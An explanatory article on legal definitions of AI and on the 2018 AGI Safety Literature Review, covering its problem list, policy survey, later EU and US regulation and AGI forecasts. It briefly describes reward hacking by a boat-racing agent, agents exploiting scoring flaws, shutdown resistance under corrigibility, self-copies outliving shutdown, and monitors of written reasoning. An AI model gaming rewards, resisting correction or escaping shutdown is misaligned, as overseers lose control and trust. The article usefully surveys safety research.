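The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, has produced the most influential definition. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised in 2023 and 2024) describes an AI system as a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same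 words.

Like the Legg–Hutter definition, both texts refer to objectives and environments. But they require a system only to have objectives, not to achieve them well, so they cover the car that cannot detect pedestrians. Neither sets any level of intelligence. The OECD's *What is AI* explains that the drafters deliberately defined an "AI system" instead of "AI", and concedes that there is a continuum with no clear dividing line.

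The EU still needs a definition of AI, because the definition determines whether the Act applies. Whether a system meets it depends almost entirely on the word "infers". The European Commission's guidelines exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, which presumably excludes an ordinary thermostat. They also list traditional chess programs, which search through possible moves and score the positions, among systems that may not meet the definition. Yet the same guidelines count search methods among the techniques of AI, and the OECD, whose definition is almost identical, uses Deep Blue as an example of an AI system. The two bodies thus seem to disagree about the same kind of program.

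When the Commission first released the guidelines in February 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) criticised the "regulatory cliff" between systems that count as AI and those that don't. The difference is smaller than that phrase suggests, since the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. Most of the heavier duties depend on what people use the system for, much as Schuett recommended. The guidelines are not binding, and they call for assessing each system on its own characteristics, which brings the EU closer to Casey and Lemley's case-by-case approach than a statutory definition would suggest.

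The Act uses generality, the feature that drew Lea to Legg and Hutter, to define a "general-purpose AI model". Such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". To assess this in practice, the Commission relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training, rather than on anything like Legg and Hutter's formula. Computation is a rough guide to ability but is much easier to check.

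Australia still has no statutory definition of AI. Legal 500, a guide to law firms, reports in its 2026 survey that the courts have not settled on one either, and that courts and regulators often use the OECD's. The national privacy regulator describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, the kind of comparison Lea had hoped to avoid. In July 2026 the government announced an Office of AI to develop mandatory standards, which may require a definition. Privacy rules that take effect on 10 December 2026 do not depend on one, because they require organisations to disclose when they use any computer program, whether or not it is AI, to make decisions that could significantly affect people.

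## The 2018 review of AGI safety research

Three years after recommending the Legg–Hutter definition to regulators, Lea co-wrote a review of AGI safety research with Hutter, one of the definition's two creators, and Tom Everitt, the lead author. The Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, describes Everitt as an ANU student specialising in AI safety. The co-authors posted a long version of the review online in May 2018 and published a shorter one that July in the survey track of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (pages 5441 to 5449 of the proceedings).

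"AGI Safety Literature Review" was meant to give newcomers an accessible, current guide to research on AGI safety. The last extensive survey, by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, was from 2014, and the field had grown a great deal since. The review begins with ways of thinking about AGI when none has been built, then covers forecasts, safety problems, design ideas and public policy.

Everitt and colleagues also have to explain why anyone should study the safety of AGI when it may never exist. They point out that a city may require earthquake-safe buildings even when an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The comparison shows that a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions, but it doesn't help much in choosing them. Engineers know roughly why buildings collapse because they have seen it happen, but AGI researchers had no failures to examine.

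The review uses the Legg–Hutter definition of intelligence to explain why AGI could be dangerous. If two agents have incompatible goals, the one better at achieving goals in many environments will usually win. An AGI more capable than people would therefore be dangerous if its goals conflicted with theirs, and intelligence alone would not give it good goals. Lea's 2015 article had not explained how intelligence relates to risk, and this argument does so, at least for very capable systems.

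### Seven groups of problems

By 2018 several organisations had published lists of open problems, often with different names for the same thing. Everitt and colleagues compared the lists and found seven recurring groups:

- **Value specification** is the problem of giving an AGI the right goals. In one experiment, a program learning to race a boat went round in circles and crashed into obstacles because its designers had specified the reward slightly wrongly.
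- **Reliability** means that the system keeps the goals its designers gave it. An AGI that rewrites its own code might change them by accident.
- **Corrigibility** means that the system cooperates when people try to correct it or switch it off. This is hard to achieve because a machine can't pursue its goal while it is off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to resist.
- **Security** is protection against attackers. Small changes to an image, for instance, can make a recognition program badly misidentify what is in it.
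- **Safe learning** means avoiding disastrous mistakes during training. A standard game-playing program makes about a million of them, such as jumping off a cliff, which is acceptable only in a game.
- **Intelligibility** means that people can understand why the system makes its decisions.
- **Societal consequences** include the effects of AGI on law, the economy, politics and war. Only one of the lists, from the Future of Life Institute, was broad enough to cover them.

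The review adds some less familiar problems. For example, an AGI might create copies of itself to help with a task, and the copies might keep running after someone shuts down the original.

Much of the review describes technical proposals, some of which are still used or studied. In one, a person repeatedly chooses the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour, and the program learns what to aim for from those choices. Developers now train chatbots with a descendant of this method. Another proposal, which Paul Christiano made in blog posts from 2014, was to reward an AI for actions that a human overseer approves of rather than for reaching a goal. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report to which Everitt contributed, describes experiments in which a version of this idea stopped AI agents from using several steps to exploit flaws in their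 scoring. Most of the related methods had not yet been tested on the most advanced systems.

Research on intelligibility has changed more. The 2018 review describes psychological tests for game-playing programs and pictures of what image-recognition networks detect. Many current models write out their reasoning, and the DeepMind report cites evidence that a monitor that reads this reasoning catches cheating far more often than one that checks only the model's actions. But the written reasoning can differ from the process that produced the answer, so a monitor can't rely on it completely.

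### Public policy in 2018

The policy section takes up about one of the paper's nine pages. The paper does not specify who wrote which part. Lea was the author with a background in regulation, and the section treats technical standards as a form of regulation, a subject close to Lea's earlier research. Lea plausibly wrote much of it, but this is an inference, and the claims belong to all three authors. ANU's catalogue entry for the paper does not help settle the question, since it lists intelligent robotics, image processing and the philosophy of cognition, but not law.

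The section starts with a disagreement over whether to regulate AI at all. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith had called for a global regulatory body. Other writers feared that regulation would limit the benefits of AI, and one of them preferred more public money for safety research. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, thought that rules and other outside pressures, which Baum called "extrinsic" measures, could backfire by prompting researchers to look for ways around them. Baum recommended "intrinsic" measures, which make researchers want to build safe AI, either alone or combined with extrinsic ones.

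The longer version of the review lists Baum's ideas for intrinsic measures:

- Build up groups and conferences that openly promote safe AI, so that it becomes the norm.
- Enlist organisations that want safe AI and pay for research, such as car manufacturers and the military.
- Stop describing AGI as a race that somebody can win, because a rushed project is likely to produce an unsafe system. Treat researchers as good people, and assure them that a focus on safety doesn't threaten their jobs.
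- Persuade researchers to say publicly that they care about safety, and remind them when they fall short. The discomfort of inconsistency may lead them to believe what they said.

These measures are cheap and need no legislation, but they mainly influence individual researchers, whose employers usually decide what to build and when to release it. A researcher who wants another six months of testing can still lose the argument to a manager who wants to release before a competitor. A rule that binds every company reduces the competitive disadvantage of delay, which is a good reason to prefer Baum's combination to the purely intrinsic approach. The review doesn't repeat Lea's 2015 call for safety certification, but it surveys other people's work, so the omission is weak evidence that he had changed his position.

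The review also reports a surprising result from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who modelled a race between teams developing AGI. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable each of them is. A team that doesn't know how far its rivals have got has some reason to keep its precautions, but if it learns that it is slightly behind, it may abandon them to catch up. The review calls this "information sharing", which is too broad, because the model covers only knowledge of the teams' capabilities and gives no reason to keep a useful safety technique secret.

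Everitt and colleagues count companies, universities and campaign groups as policymakers alongside public bodies, because the guidelines and technical standards these groups write can amount to "private" regulation. The engineers' association IEEE was writing guidance on ethical design. Companies had their own policies, and some were developing joint recommendations through a consortium, the Partnership on AI. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC had set up a committee on AI, which later produced ISO 42001, the standard for managing AI risks. Private rules can therefore last and spread, but the review does not discuss what happens when the people writing them have a commercial interest in the outcome, as patent owners did on telecommunications committees.

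On government policy, the authors wrote that "public policy on AGI does not exist". They meant that states rarely separated it from policy on AI in general, which typically paired generous funding with early study of the ethical, legal and social issues. Their examples were these:

- In the European Union, public bodies and industry partners had committed more than €3 billion to AI and robotics. The EU had consulted twice on a civil liability framework and had new data protection rules on automated decisions.
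- South Korea and Japan had rapidly started large investment programmes after the program AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go and China's recent moves. Japan was also allowing regulatory experiments in some sectors.
- The United Kingdom had begun work on a national framework and established a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.
- The United States had started towards a federal framework under President Obama. The Trump administration abandoned it to concentrate mainly on military spending on AI and cyber-security.

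One detail was out of date when the review appeared. The authors wrote that the European Commission had no overall AI policy yet and that one was due no earlier than April 2018, but the Commission published its strategy on 25 April. They had consulted several of their online policy sources in February and March and evidently didn't revise the sentence.

They were most worried about talk of an AI "arms race" between states. President Putin had said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would lead the world. China had announced in July that it aimed to be the global leader by 2030, and was competing with the United States for researchers. The review concludes that companies, professional bodies and research institutes would "have to work hard" to moderate this trend, but doesn't explain how they could. A standards committee can influence what its members build, but it has no obvious way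 to restrain a government that regards AI as a military advantage.

### The law on advanced AI in late 2026

The claim that AGI policy did not exist was fair in 2018 but is no longer true in substance, although the law uses other terms. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

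Some of these duties address problems the review collected. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves among the possible systemic risks, and mentions unintended problems of control. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice in 2025, which sets out how companies can comply and treats loss of control as a risk they must assess. The code combines the public and private regulation that the review described. Companies that don't sign it must still obey the Act.

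Congress has moved more slowly. In December 2026, the publication Transformer described three major proposals on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. This liability provision resembles the one Lea suggested in 2015.

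Both the EU's law and the American proposals rely mainly on extrinsic measures. This is consistent with Baum's argument, because he warned that researchers would look for ways around rules and never denied that governments would pass them. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation, so a developer could avoid the presumption by staying just below that threshold. Regulators can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but they first have to notice it.

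### When AGI might arrive

Everitt and colleagues gave the median forecasts from surveys of AI researchers as "between 2040 and 2061". The range combines three surveys that each asked about a different event: one by Baum and two colleagues, one by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, and one by Katja Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, and the Forecasting Research Institute published new forecasts in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

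| Survey | Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues (2011) | Superhuman AGI | 2045 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2016) | Machines can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 to 2050, depending on the group |
| Grace and colleagues (2017) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | The same | 2047 |
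| Forecasting Research Institute (2026) | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The early surveys were weaker evidence than the range suggests. Baum and colleagues asked only 21 people, all of them at a conference on AGI. The longer version of the review gives 550 as the size of Müller and Bostrom's survey, but that is roughly how many people they invited, and about 170 replied. Wording also had a large effect. In the 2017 study, some respondents were asked instead when machines could fully automate every occupation. Their median was about 2138, more than seventy years after the median for the original question, although the two events are almost the same.

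The comparison between the two surveys by Grace and colleagues is the most useful because the question did not change. The forecast moved 14 years earlier in the seven years between the surveys. The 2026 medians still fall within the review's range, but the institute polled its panel in April and May, before OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for any computer. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof.

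Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter and Shane Legg, wrote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that AGI may come "perhaps within the next decade or less". They also said it might take longer, and called predicting AI progress notoriously difficult.

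Faster growth in computing power does not explain the shorter forecasts. According to the review, the computing power available for AI had been doubling every three to four months, or growing eight- to sixteenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, or effectively about tenfold when more efficient algorithms are included. The biggest change since 2018 has been in what the systems can do with that computing power.

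AGI has arguably arrived already by the review's definition, which covers any system that matches people in "a wide variety of cognitive tasks". In 2018, the review could still describe every existing system as confined to a narrow domain, such as board games or driving. Genewein and colleagues list AI systems that have since produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. They still treat AGI as a future event, as do most forecasters, because they have a more demanding standard in mind. "A wide variety" is much easier to satisfy than "every task", and a law that used the review's definition would invite litigation over the difference.

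### Influence and later work

Later researchers have cited the review mainly as a guide to the field. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* places it among the "landmark research" in AI safety, alongside Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to the same passage, such work had to focus on particular designs or levels of capability, and a maturing field should examine a wider range of systems.

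More than seven years after the 2018 review was published, Google DeepMind researchers cited it in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) on AI alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. They argue that AGI may first emerge from many limited agents that trade skills and delegate tasks to one another. The 2018 review had raised a similar possibility in one sentence, that a group of specialised AI tools might together behave like an agent. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that accountability is hard to trace when many agents contribute to one result, a problem Lea's Farmer B faced with a tractor that ran code from several developers.

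There is less evidence that the policy section influenced later work. Both of these papers cite the review for its coverage of safety research, and the literature on governance soon became too large for a one-page summary. Matthijs Maas's 2023 review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides that literature into work that clarifies the problems, work that identifies who could act and how, and work that proposes specific policies.

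Everitt and Hutter have continued to publish on AGI, but no later writing by Lea on AI is known. The review is the latest publication listed on Lea's dblp page, which dates from April 2024. However, dblp is a computer science bibliography and could easily miss an article in a law journal.
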